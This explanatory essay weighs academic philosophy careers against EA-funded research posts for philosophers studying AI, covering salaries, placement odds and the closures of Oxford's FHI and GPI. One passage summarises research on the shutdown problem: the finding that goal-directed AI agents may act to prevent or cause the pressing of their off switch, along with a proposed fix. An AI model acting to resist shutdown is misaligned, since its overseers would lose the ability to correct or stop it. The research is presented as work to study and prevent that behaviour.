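# Tenure-track philosophy or EA-funded research: the career choice for philosophers concerned about AI

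## The two kinds of job and who chooses between them

Philosophers who want to study the risks and ethics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have two main career options. One is an academic career aimed at tenure, a permanent university appointment that the employer can end only for serious cause, financial emergency or, in many places, closure of the programme. The other is a research job funded mainly by donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The name "EA" also covers the donors and organisations around the movement. AI companies have recently begun to hire philosophers too. Google DeepMind appointed the Cambridge academic Henry Shevlin as its "Philosopher" from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

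### The academic path

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that is part of EA, describes the usual timetable in its career review *Philosophy academia*. A successful philosopher spends five to seven years on a PhD, two to three in short-term jobs, and five to nine in a tenure-track post before getting tenure. Each stage tends to be at a different university, often in a different part of the world.

An American PhD usually includes a master's degree, while students in Britain normally need one before starting a PhD, which takes three to four years. The next step is the postdoc, a fixed-term research job between the PhD and a permanent post. AI is now a recognised subject for postdocs. New York University's philosophy department advertised for up to three people in the philosophy of AI and of mind to start in 2026 (*Post-Doctoral Associate/Research Scientist*). Milan Mossé, a Stanford postdoc with a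 philosophy PhD from Berkeley, is designing tests of whether language models that screen résumés discriminate.

A tenure-track post, usually called an assistant professorship, is a probationary university job. After several years, colleagues and outside referees judge the candidate's publications, teaching and service to the department. Those who pass get tenure and usually promotion to associate professor, while those who fail normally have to leave. Most people who start on this path never get tenure. Those who do take 12 to 19 years from the start of the PhD, so someone who starts an American PhD in autumn 2027 could expect tenure between 2039 and 2046.

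British universities have no tenure in this sense. A new lecturer typically gets an open-ended contract from the start, with a few years' probation and no single all-or-nothing decision at the end. The job is less secure than a tenured one, though. The Education Reform Act 1988 opened the way for universities to make redundant any academic appointed or promoted from late 1987 on, and a permanent lecturer whose department closes can lose their job much as other employees can.

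### Three forms of EA-funded post

Much of the money for EA-funded research comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and has long been the largest funder of this field. Most of the grant money it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 it expects to direct around $1 billion to its work on global catastrophic risks, which covers AI and biosecurity, though very little of that goes to philosophers.

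EA-funded posts take three forms. The oldest is the donor-funded institute inside a university, and the model for philosophers was Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI). It opened with gifts from Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and Open Philanthropy, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford*. GPI did global priorities research, which is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. Oxford was its host institution, the body that legally employs grant-funded researchers and controls their contracts and accounts. GPI closed in July 2025, a year after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so anyone who wants this kind of job has to look elsewhere.

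The closest existing equivalent is probably NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, led by the philosopher Jeff Sebo. It studies the nature and value of nonhuman minds, including digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or deserve moral concern. The center has been hiring in 2026, though the job described in NYU's *Researcher* is largely project management. At Cambridge, the former GPI researcher Lucius Caviola leads a new initiative. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Digital Minds* says it brings together philosophers, social scientists, AI researchers and policymakers. It is unclear how much either one relies on EA donors for salaries. Caviola is also an assistant professor, which shows that one person can work in both worlds.

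The second form is the independent nonprofit. The newest and by far the richest of these employers is Resolution, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as Resolution's sole funder to start with. Of the grant, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. In September 2026 Resolution advertised for philosophers to work in its Berkeley office. Its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists topics including what honesty means for an AI model, what would make a model morally competent, and how much conceptual reasoning people should delegate to machines. Rethink Priorities, an older nonprofit, is a more typical size, with a core budget of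 $7.5 million for 2026 across all its subjects. Its AI Cognition Initiative includes philosophers, and Rethink Priorities raises donations for it directly.

The remaining form is the personal grant. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, ran a round for work on digital minds that closed on 24 July 2026. The research fellowships in its *Request for Proposals* (2026) last one to two years and are for people with doctorates in computer science, neuroscience, law, medicine, applied social science and related technical fields, with philosophy not listed. Philosophers could instead apply for project grants or for career development fellowships, which run from a few months to a year and can cover PhD study, a postdoc or a course buy-out (a payment to a university that releases an academic from teaching). This is slightly odd, because the funder does want philosophers. zdgroff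 (2026) asked for more work from them on what it is to experience something as good or bad when announcing the round in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*. Longview ran a similar round in 2025, so another in 2027 would not be a surprise, but it is too uncertain to plan a year around.

### What the philosophers work on

The Global Priorities Institute's publication list gives a fair picture of the research. One strand concerns shutdown. An AI system with a goal may have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it will achieve less once it is off. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents whose preferences meet a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their off switch, even if they must give something up to do so. Thornley suggests giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers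 some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. It would then have little reason to give anything up to influence the switch. Thornley and four co-authors later trained simple artificial agents with a reward scheme based on this idea, which encourages them to pursue their goals well for any given running time and to choose at random between running times.

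A second strand concerns whether AI systems could have moral status, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by ten authors including Sebo, David Chalmers and GPI's Patrick Butlin, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies should start assessing their systems for both. It does not claim that any existing system is conscious.

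GPI also employed sceptics, such as David Thorstad. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving AI would set off runaway growth in intelligence. That idea has led quite a few EA donors to worry about AI. Both this paper and Thornley's appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, an ordinary academic journal. A professor could have written either, given the time, so for much of this work the choice of job depends more on the terms of employment than on the subject.

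### Pay and teaching

American philosophers earn less than most of their colleagues. Across all subjects and full-time ranks, men averaged $130,064 and women $108,678, according to the American Association of University Professors' *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026). An earlier survey by CUPA-HR, the association for university personnel staff, found that philosophy and religious studies had the lowest median tenure-track salaries of any discipline.

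The salary evidence for new assistant professors is patchier. *Assistant Professor of Philosophy* collects work-visa filings specific to philosophy, but there were only 22 in 2024. Truman State University's *Faculty Salaries* (2026) is more recent but covers all subjects at one public university in Missouri. The table compares both with current EA-funded offers, including the range in Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)*, a post on the technical side of a team that also includes philosophers.

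| Post | Annual pay | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor, all subjects, Truman State University | $66,832 on average | 2025–26 |
| Assistant professor of philosophy, visa filings in *Assistant Professor of Philosophy* | median $78,000; middle half $67,854 to $97,798 | 2024 |
| Researcher, Rethink Priorities | $75,900 to $125,400 | 2026 |
| Research fellow paid through a university, Longview Philanthropy | $55,000 to $120,000, plus benefits | 2026 |
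| Research fellow paid directly, Longview Philanthropy | $80,000 to $150,000, to cover everything | 2026 |
| Research scientist in philosophy, levels 3 and 4, Resolution | $236,000 or $346,000 | 2026 |

Resolution's lowest salary is three times the median in the visa filings, and its highest level pays $930,000. These are Berkeley salaries, and Resolution describes its pay as "well above nonprofit and academic norms", so they aren't typical of EA-funded philosophy. Rethink Priorities' range starts at about the same salary as an assistant professor's, but goes higher.

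Direct grants are worth less than they look. Fellows must buy their own health insurance, and Longview suggests that they use 5 to 10 percent of the stipend for research and conference travel. According to the AAUP, American universities spend an average of $15,034 a year on medical benefits for each full-time academic they cover. Subtracting both costs from the minimum stipend of $80,000 leaves roughly $57,000 to $61,000, before any saving for retirement. Career development fellows cannot count on that minimum, since Longview sets their stipends case by case.

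The pay gap between the best EA-funded jobs and academia has probably widened. 80,000 Hours put starting pay on the tenure track at $42,000 to $95,000 in 2019, and since then average full-time faculty salaries in America have fallen by about 9.5 percent after inflation. Part-time teachers paid by the course are at the bottom of the academic pay scale. The AAUP found that they averaged $4,093 for a standard course in 2024–25, so teaching eight courses in a year would bring in less than $33,000.

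For many researchers, teaching load matters more than salary. There is no good recent survey of philosophers' teaching loads, but loads change slowly, so older figures should still be roughly right. According to 80,000 Hours' *Academic research*, a typical load is 10 to 12 hours a week during term, excluding preparation, marking and supervision. Philosophers at prestigious research universities may spend over half their time on research, while those at teaching-oriented universities may spend less than a fifth. 80,000 Hours reports that many people struggle to do research on a "4-4" load (four courses in each of two semesters) and considers a 5-5 load close to prohibitive.

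Resolution lists no teaching among its philosophers' duties, though senior ones may supervise junior colleagues. Judging by these duties, a philosopher there could do five times as much research as a professor at a teaching-oriented university, but at most about twice as much as one at a leading research university. Academics who enjoy teaching or think it valuable would also not count all their teaching hours as lost.

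### Who faces the choice

Besides pay and time, the choice involves security, prestige, freedom to choose topics and influence on AI. Tenure gives more security than any grant can. Professors also have a standing with journalists and policymakers that employees of a year-old nonprofit lack. Freedom is harder to compare. Professors have no boss setting their research agenda, but until they have tenure they need to publish what journals will accept. EA-funded researchers may escape that pressure, but their funders have preferences too. Longview Philanthropy, for example, is less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind than work on how society should respond to AI.

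Which job gives a philosopher more influence over AI depends heavily on when the important decisions are made. Resolution says that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in the next few years. If so, the slow pace of academic philosophy is a serious drawback, since a paper often takes a year to write and then six months to several years to appear. If the important decisions stretch over decades, a tenured philosopher with students and a public reputation may well have more effect than a researcher whose grant has run out.

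How much these goods matter differs for three kinds of people. The first is someone deciding whether to start a PhD, which takes five to seven years in America. Both kinds of employer value the degree, though Resolution will also accept a record of rigorous research in its place. Tenure is so distant for this person that it should count for little, and the decision depends mainly on what else they could do with those years.

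The realistic choice for a new PhD is often between a postdoc and an EA-funded post, and seldom between tenure and a grant. Both jobs usually have fixed-term funding, so they differ little in security at this stage. Pay, research time and what each job leads to ought to matter more.

Moving into AI before tenure can hurt a philosopher's chances of getting it, and 80,000 Hours suggests that academics whose careers would suffer from a change of topic may do better to wait. After tenure, a philosopher can take up AI without resigning, perhaps with a course buy-out to free up time. Some academics do resign. Daniel Murfet, for example, left a tenured post to work on alignment and was one of the founders of Resolution when it launched under the name Sequent.

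## The tenure-track job: odds, incentives and what tenure protects

### The odds at each stage

80,000 Hours estimates that someone applying to a top philosophy PhD programme has a 1 to 2 percent chance of becoming a successful researcher whose work does some good. The estimate comes from a career review that Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, drafted in 2015 and Arden Koehler, then a philosophy graduate student at NYU, greatly revised in 2019. 80,000 Hours calls the review a "shallow investigation", and its job placement data run from 2012 to 2016.

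The estimate multiplies four chances. An applicant has about a 0.07 chance of getting into one of the top 15 programmes. Each programme admits roughly 4 to 8 percent of applicants, and applying to several helps less than one might hope because they tend to pick the same people. About 75 percent of those admitted finish the degree. Close to 30 percent of those who finish then get a permanent or tenure-track post at a university that grants PhDs, which 80,000 Hours treats as a research job. An admitted student therefore has about a 0.22 chance of getting such a post. 80,000 Hours guesses that someone who gets one has a 0.75 chance of staying in the profession and doing useful research. The product, 0.07 × 0.22 × 0.75, is about 1.2 percent.

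For someone already admitted, the 0.07 no longer applies and the remaining factors give about 17 percent, but 80,000 Hours puts the figure at "just over 20%" without showing how it got there. The likely explanation is in a note, where it suggests raising the estimate somewhat because people also do very successful research after coming from, or while working at, a wider range of universities. Only the point about where people work applies to a student at a top programme. About 25 percent of these programmes' graduates take jobs at universities without a PhD programme, and if one in five of them did important research anyway, the 17 percent would rise to just over 20. That seems a fair allowance. Or the figure could be a mistake, since 0.22, the chance of getting a research post whether or not the research is useful, is also just over 20 percent.

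The gap matters much less than the stage a person has reached. The table applies 80,000 Hours' factors to four people, without the upward adjustment.

| Position | What still has to go right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant to top programmes | Admission, completion, research post, useful work | 1.2% |
| Student at a top programme | Completion, research post, useful work | 17% |
| New PhD from a top programme | Research post, useful work | 22% |
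| Holder of a research post | Useful work, including staying in the profession | 75% |

The 1.2 percent figure doesn't apply to someone who already has a tenure-track offer from a research university. It is low because most applicants are not admitted, some students drop out and most graduates find no research post, and this person has already passed those stages. They may still fail to get tenure, and the department's record is a better guide to that risk than any national average.

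The low odds matter a lot to someone deciding whether to start a PhD, and they are worse outside the top programmes. Of the 133 institutions in the older data, 90 placed fewer than 10 percent of their graduates at research-focused universities, and 41 placed none. Applicants would probably also give up good prospects elsewhere, since prospective philosophy students score higher in verbal reasoning and analytical writing on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, than those in any other field.

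### Newer figures on placement

Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), a project that tracks the careers of philosophy PhDs, completed its latest survey on 31 December 2025. In *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, Jennings (2026) reports on 6,314 people who graduated from 149 programmes between 2014 and 2024. Forty percent had a permanent academic job, 34 percent had a temporary one, 17 percent worked outside academia, and the rest were unknown. The permanent share was 41 percent in the previous update two years earlier. Among the most recent graduates, 34 percent had a permanent academic job, compared with 30 percent of the equivalent group in 2022, but APDA's records for the class of 2024 are incomplete, so the improvement may not be real.

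At the ten most successful programmes, between 65 and 72 percent of graduates had permanent jobs. These rates are more than double 80,000 Hours' 30 percent, but they include jobs with heavy teaching and little time for research. In APDA's 2017 report, summarised in Daily Nous' *Philosophy PhD Program Rankings*, Michigan and Princeton each had 60 percent of graduates in permanent posts, but Michigan had only 20 percent at PhD-granting universities and Princeton 36. At Georgetown the two rates were 61 and 4 percent. So 30 percent may still be about right for research jobs. Oxford, which 80,000 Hours considered the best university for global priorities research, is missing from Jennings's list of the 71 programmes with above-average placement.

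Lassiter (2025), in *How Many People Applied for Academic Philosophy Jobs in 2024?*, surveyed hiring committee chairs and found an average of about 137 applicants per job. One postdoc and one tenure-track post, both at research universities, drew more than 600 each. Only 72 of 229 chairs replied, and PhD-granting universities replied more often than others. The average also overstates the difficulty for any one applicant, who will usually apply for many jobs.

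Publications seem to help more than teaching. *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* (LaCroix 2026) used the same APDA survey and found that the typical philosopher had one article at graduation and four when they got their first permanent job. Those who got permanent jobs had averaged 2.6 articles at graduation, against 1.5 for those in temporary academic jobs. The permanent group had taught slightly fewer different courses, probably because the programmes with the best placement records require less teaching. The number of articles at graduation has not risen over the past decade, though many job seekers believe it has.

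### The demand for AI specialists

These averages cover all of philosophy, but demand has shifted towards AI. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) counted adverts on PhilJobs, the main job board for academic philosophy in the English-speaking world. AI-related posts rose from about 1 percent of adverts in 2013 to 16 percent in 2025.

Lassiter used Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search for adverts that mentioned AI or related terms such as machine learning, robotics and neural networks. An audit then removed 27 false matches, and a second search added 32 adverts that the first had missed. Lassiter estimates that about 11 percent of the remaining matches are also false, while some relevant adverts are missing, and puts the overall uncertainty at 10 to 15 percent in any year. If that is a percentage of the count, the 2025 share is roughly 14 to 18 percent. Most of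 the false matches date from before 2019, so the real growth may have been a little steeper than the count shows.

However, the share of adverts that mention AI can rise without any increase in AI jobs. If 60 out of 500 adverts mention AI, the share is 12 percent. If the total then falls to 375 and 60 still mention AI, the share rises to 16 percent. Meyvis (2026) points out in *AI and the job market for philosophers* that the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because total adverts fell, not because there were more AI jobs. Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, puts the latest share above 20 percent, but that figure is based on only part of 2026.

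The share also doesn't show how many people compete for each AI job, and job seekers can respond to the adverts by writing about AI. In a comment on the Daily Nous version of Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, an American adjunct (a part-time teacher) advised them to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications and go back to their own interests once hired. The search terms do not separate work on the risks of advanced AI from work on other topics, such as robots in care homes.

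Still, tenure-track posts have outnumbered fixed-term ones among the AI adverts in every full year since 2017. In *The Department of Philosophy is hiring in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence!*, for example, the University of South Carolina advertised a tenure-track assistant professorship starting in August 2026.

It is too early to see much effect on placement. Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS* reports that among 2021–2026 graduates, those in value theory (which includes ethics) and history did better than those in metaphysics, mind, language, logic or science. This suggests that a student interested in the ethics of AI has a somewhat better chance than one interested in AI consciousness. But most of these graduates chose their subject before the AI adverts took off.

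### Whether academic incentives discourage useful work

A philosopher who gets one of these jobs may not be free to do the most useful work. 80,000 Hours argues that philosophers advance by publishing many rigorous papers with novel theses on topics their colleagues find intellectually interesting. Defending a conventional view, supporting someone else's work or applying known ideas to a practical problem earns less prestige, even when it does more good. Suppose an AI company has to decide by spring which of two familiar accounts of honesty to use in training a model. A careful comparison could help the company a lot but do almost nothing for the author's career, and a journal might not publish it until the model was obsolete.

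Prestige narrows the options further. In 2023 a philosophy graduate student in America wrote on the EA Forum that one article in a top-three journal probably outweighs five in top-thirty journals, and that articles in lower-ranked journals count for little. The student also advised PhD applicants to avoid a writing sample that mentions effective altruism, cites EA sources or takes up a topic that only EAs discuss. The student thought it was fine to list EA activities on a CV, and said applicants could change their focus once admitted.

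One commenter disagreed in part, having recently got into a top programme despite a clear association with EA. This is weaker counter-evidence than it sounds, because the commenter's writing sample had cited only published papers and books from Oxford University Press, and the commenter agreed that relying on EA sources was risky. Both sides were relying mostly on personal experience, and applicants rarely learn why a committee chose them. But the advice is easy to follow, since most questions about AI risk can be put in terms any philosopher would recognise.

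Demand for AI specialists has weakened one part of the argument for waiting for tenure. When 1 percent of job adverts mentioned AI, specialising in it hurt a philosopher's job prospects, but now it probably helps. 80,000 Hours' advice to wait dates from 2019 at the latest and looks out of date for AI as a whole, though it may still hold for narrow questions that few departments care about.

The rest of the argument still holds. Departments that want a philosopher of AI still look for novel papers in good journals, and slow publication is a bigger problem in this field than in most. Leiter Reports predicts "a lot of weak appointments", because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. Meyvis is more hopeful, arguing that nobody has long experience with generative AI and that philosophers ought to be doing some of the work. If Leiter is right, someone who knows the subject has an unusually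 good chance of getting a job in the next few years.

The pressure to publish is also lighter than it sounds. Publishing four articles by the time of a first permanent job, often several years after the PhD, leaves room for some that matter outside philosophy. A professor at a research university who commented on LaCroix's article wrote that their department wants to see one or two publications and then judges the quality of the ideas. Another commenter, the philosopher Brian Weatherson, had happily hired people with no publications, but would worry about someone who still had none after two or three years as a postdoc. 80,000 Hours notes that social impact counts for 25 percent of the assessment that decides much of British universities' research funding. Academic incentives therefore discourage useful work without ruling it out, and they most discourage urgent, practical or collaborative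 projects.

### What tenure protects

Tenure removes much of this pressure. A tenured philosopher can drop a fashionable topic for an important one or spend six years on a book about the moral status of AI. They can argue in public that AI companies should stop training larger models, or that the worry about AI is overblown. Colleagues may disapprove and pay rises may be small, but these choices are not normally grounds for dismissal. Philosophers also apply for grants less often than academics in many other fields, so their salary pays for most of what they need. It is hard to think of better terms for work on a question that will still be open in ten years. The bioethicist Daniel Fogal told Wired, in remarks that Moneywise reprinted, that the best philosophy tends to happen slowly and not in response to market demand.

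Tenure's protection for unpopular views has limits. The State University of New York at Fredonia banned Stephen Kershnar, a tenured philosopher, from campus after he joined a philosophical discussion of adult-child sex on a podcast. He sued. According to Leiter Reports' *SUNY Fredonia to eliminate philosophy department* (2025), he spent several years on paid leave. The university then decided to close the department, where he was the only remaining tenured or tenure-track philosopher. Bucknam reports in *Banned professor Stephen Kershar faces job loss* that his appointment was to end on 31 August 2026.

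Tenure kept Kershnar on salary for years, when an employee on a yearly contract would probably have lost their salary quickly. It did not keep him in the classroom or save his job once the department closed. The closure may have been unrelated to the controversy. Fredonia has a structural deficit, and *Budget Cuts*, a Daily Nous post, lists sociology, French and industrial management among the other programmes recommended for closure.

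Universities can cut academic posts without being close to bankruptcy. Baldwin Wallace University in Ohio is cutting ten to move money to programmes with more students, and *Campus closures, mergers, and cuts* (2026) notes that the university did not claim a financial emergency. The programmes it is closing include economics and physics, so teaching a practical subject does not guarantee a safe job. In 2023 Newman University in Kansas ended eight majors, including philosophy, and dismissed ten academics. Many were tenured professors with decades of service, according to Billingham (2023).

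Dropping a philosophy major does not always eliminate philosophy jobs. The University of Wyoming will stop offering its philosophy major to new students in autumn 2027, but Daily Nous' *University of Wyoming to Drop Philosophy Major* reports that they will still be able to major in "philosophy and religion". At Monmouth College in Illinois, however, the one remaining philosophy post ended with the major, according to Daily Nous' *Monmouth College Eliminating Its Philosophy Major*. Cuts can also affect prospective PhD students, and Georgetown's philosophy department admitted none for 2026–27.

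British philosophers, who have no tenure in the American sense, are more exposed to job cuts. Daily Nous' *Cuts and Threats to Philosophy Programs* lists the University of Hertfordshire, which will stop teaching philosophy in about two years. The University of Nottingham plans to cut 600 full-time academics across all subjects from January 2027, with compulsory redundancies if necessary. Dundee announced that it would end its philosophy degree from 2027, then partly relented after a petition. Amanda Askell, a Dundee graduate, leads the Anthropic team that shapes the character of its Claude models. Keohane (2026), in *The AI era is exactly the wrong time*, used her career to argue for keeping the programme. As a reader replied, very few philosophy graduates get jobs like hers, so AI companies' demand for philosophers is unlikely to save many departments.

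Departments that carry on as usual rarely make the news, so reports of closures don't show how likely any one philosopher is to lose a job. The yearly risk is probably small at a rich research university and much higher where one or two philosophers teach a handful of majors. People without tenure usually lose their jobs first. In December 2024 Portland State University told three long-serving philosophers, none of them on the tenure track, that it would not renew their contracts (Leiter Reports, *The quiet bloodbath developing at Portland State University*, 2024). The university was later ordered to reinstate philosophers and others it had laid off, so people without tenure can still have employment rights. Anyone weighing a tenure-track offer can gauge the risk by asking how many students the department has, how many permanent colleagues are left, and whether the university is running a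 deficit.

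## The EA-funded research post: how it is paid for, renewed and ended

An EA-funded post inside a university depends on four separate decisions. A donor provides money, a grantmaker recommends who should get it, a host institution accepts it, and the head of an institute offers someone a contract. GPI was funded this way. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Good Ventures, recommended two grants to GPI totalling £2,395,000 and sent them through Oxford University and the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity.

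The people at each step can end the post, often for reasons that have nothing to do with the researcher's work.

| Who | What they control | How they have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Which subjects get money | Good Ventures declined to fund research on digital minds in 2024 |
| Grantmaker | Which applications succeed | The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it in 2026 |
| Host institution | Hiring, contracts and accounts | Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute from 2020 |
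| Head of the institute | Who gets a contract, and who gets a second one | The Future of Humanity Institute offered extensions to about 30 percent of its hires |

An independent nonprofit employs its own staff, so no university can freeze its hiring, but the other three steps remain.

### The rise and closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it took academic grants for lower-priority subjects. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006, recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that staff sometimes did such research "just to pay the bills".

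FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Staff wrote the papers they had promised and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about. One member complained that private donors might be put off by the less relevant papers, which would leave FHI even more dependent on academic grants. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on risk in the insurance industry. Sandberg considers that work useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

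Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, which freed it to hire for whatever its leaders thought important. The second grant was about three times what FHI had received from Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors between 2005 and 2016, and was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI set up a biosecurity team, PhD scholarships and a two-year programme for young researchers, and had about 40 staff at its peak.

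But the faculty still had to process every appointment. According to Sandberg, it had too little administrative capacity to hire everyone the grant could pay for, and from 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The AI governance team, FHI's largest, left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that the faculty occasionally eased the freeze after negotiation, but that by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure a month beforehand, when an IT worker told him he would have to return his computer.

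A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent, so FHI, unusually, did not close for lack of money. University College London, by contrast, said its Institute of Advanced Studies was financially unsustainable when it announced that the institute would close in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026). FHI's staff had a rich and willing funder, but Oxford employed them, so the funder could not renew their contracts.

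Even in good times, most of those contracts ran for only two or three years, and Sandberg estimates from memory that FHI offered an extension to maybe 30 percent of the people it hired. He defends the policy by saying that Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. FHI did not necessarily consider the other 70 percent failures, since some probably left early for better jobs and others came for the two-year programme.

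Still, a new PhD in a post like this would be unwise to count on a second contract. Universities mostly advertise in autumn for jobs that start the following autumn, so someone with two years of funding has to start applying after about a year, with whatever they have published by then. The freeze also made renewal depend on when a contract ended. Anyone who joined FHI in autumn 2020 would have needed a new contract in 2022 or 2023, when the institute was least able to offer one.

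### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has said very little about the closure. In the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he heard was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

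In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation" and says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough reports a more serious case, in which donors offered to pay for an expansion of FHI's Covid forecasting. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

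Sandberg also accepts some of the blame, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious missteps in its communications with other parts of Oxford. Some of his former colleagues are harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became FHI's administrator in 2011, thinks it constantly did itself serious harm by being uncooperative over matters unrelated to its intellectual independence. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He started meeting the man once a month, and they found a way to do nearly everything FHI wanted.

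Relations between FHI and Oxford got worse as FHI grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter arguing that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

The press has focused more on two scandals. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who had planned to give large sums to causes like FHI's, turned out in late 2022 to have swindled his customers. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

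Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, which began in 2020. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, whom Oxford consulted in a review of FHI's position before the email came out, said the relationship was already "highly dysfunctional" by then. The scandals may still have mattered at the end. FHI's leaders were looking for another home at Oxford, perhaps in the physics faculty or a college, and the director's suspension can't have helped them find one.

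GPI is a useful comparison because it belonged to the same faculty as FHI, later shared a building with it and had some of the same funders. According to *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, GPI ran a hiring round in autumn 2020, about when FHI's freeze began, and three new philosophy postdocs arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. So the faculty was not refusing to host all EA-funded philosophers. It doesn't seem to have objected to AI as a subject either, since Oxford announced a new AI lab in the same faculty within four months of closing FHI (Ough, *The Misfit Prodigy*, 2025).

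The most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew a faculty that had little capacity or desire to administer it, and then handled the relationship badly. It had become larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* had heard that the trouble began when FHI hired lots of junior people, which is only gossip but fits the dates. The main weakness of this explanation is that nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the faculty might well give a different account.

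In a 2019 exercise on what might destroy FHI, many of its staff suggested some version of administrative trouble, and some mentioned a hiring freeze.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seems to have had a better relationship with Oxford's philosophy faculty than the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did, but it closed only 15 months after FHI. GPI gave no reason in its closing statement, and Oxford does not appear to have published one.

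Lack of money is an obvious possible reason for GPI's closure, but the evidence is too thin to establish it. GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Eva Vivalt, its second director, acknowledged as she was leaving, about a year before GPI closed, that funding was harder to get than before. But she also said that GPI had never depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily as people assumed, and that it had cut back a fellowship programme mainly because of the staff time it took.

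Vivalt's own position was much safer than that of most of her staff. She explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took the job on leave from the University of Toronto. An academic whose employer grants a few years' leave from a permanent post loses little if an EA-funded institute closes, but a postdoc there has no job to go back to.

### The work, and who chooses the topics

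Robert Long became a research fellow at FHI in October 2020, while finishing a philosophy PhD at NYU. In a later account of the job, he traces it back to a 2016 EA conference, where he presented a poster partly because NYU would then pay for his travel. Meeting people there probably led to a summer at GPI, which led to a summer at the research group AI Impacts, and a friend from that circle encouraged him to apply to FHI. The application involved a research proposal, a writing sample (he sent a paper on fairness in machine learning), a timed test of two or three hours and two interviews.

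On an ideal day, Long spent about three hours of the morning reading and writing for his most important project, on how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Meetings and email filled the afternoon. One week's tasks included revising a paper, attending a reading group on digital minds, talking to a DeepMind scientist and meeting a student he was mentoring. He had no fixed schedule and hardly anyone to make him work, so he set himself deadlines with money at stake. He thought the freedom to work on very hard problems was both the best and the worst thing about the job, and he rarely knew whether he had made any progress.

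This freedom was limited, because FHI had chosen his subject. He had proposed research on whether AI could reach human-level intelligence without fundamentally new ideas, but the interviewers were not especially excited by it. They wanted someone to start work on digital minds, a subject he had never officially studied. He agreed to try, and got the job. He went on to lead FHI's programme on digital minds and became the first author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. But a young philosopher who changes subject to suit an employer risks finding that nobody still wants to fund the new subject when the contract ends.

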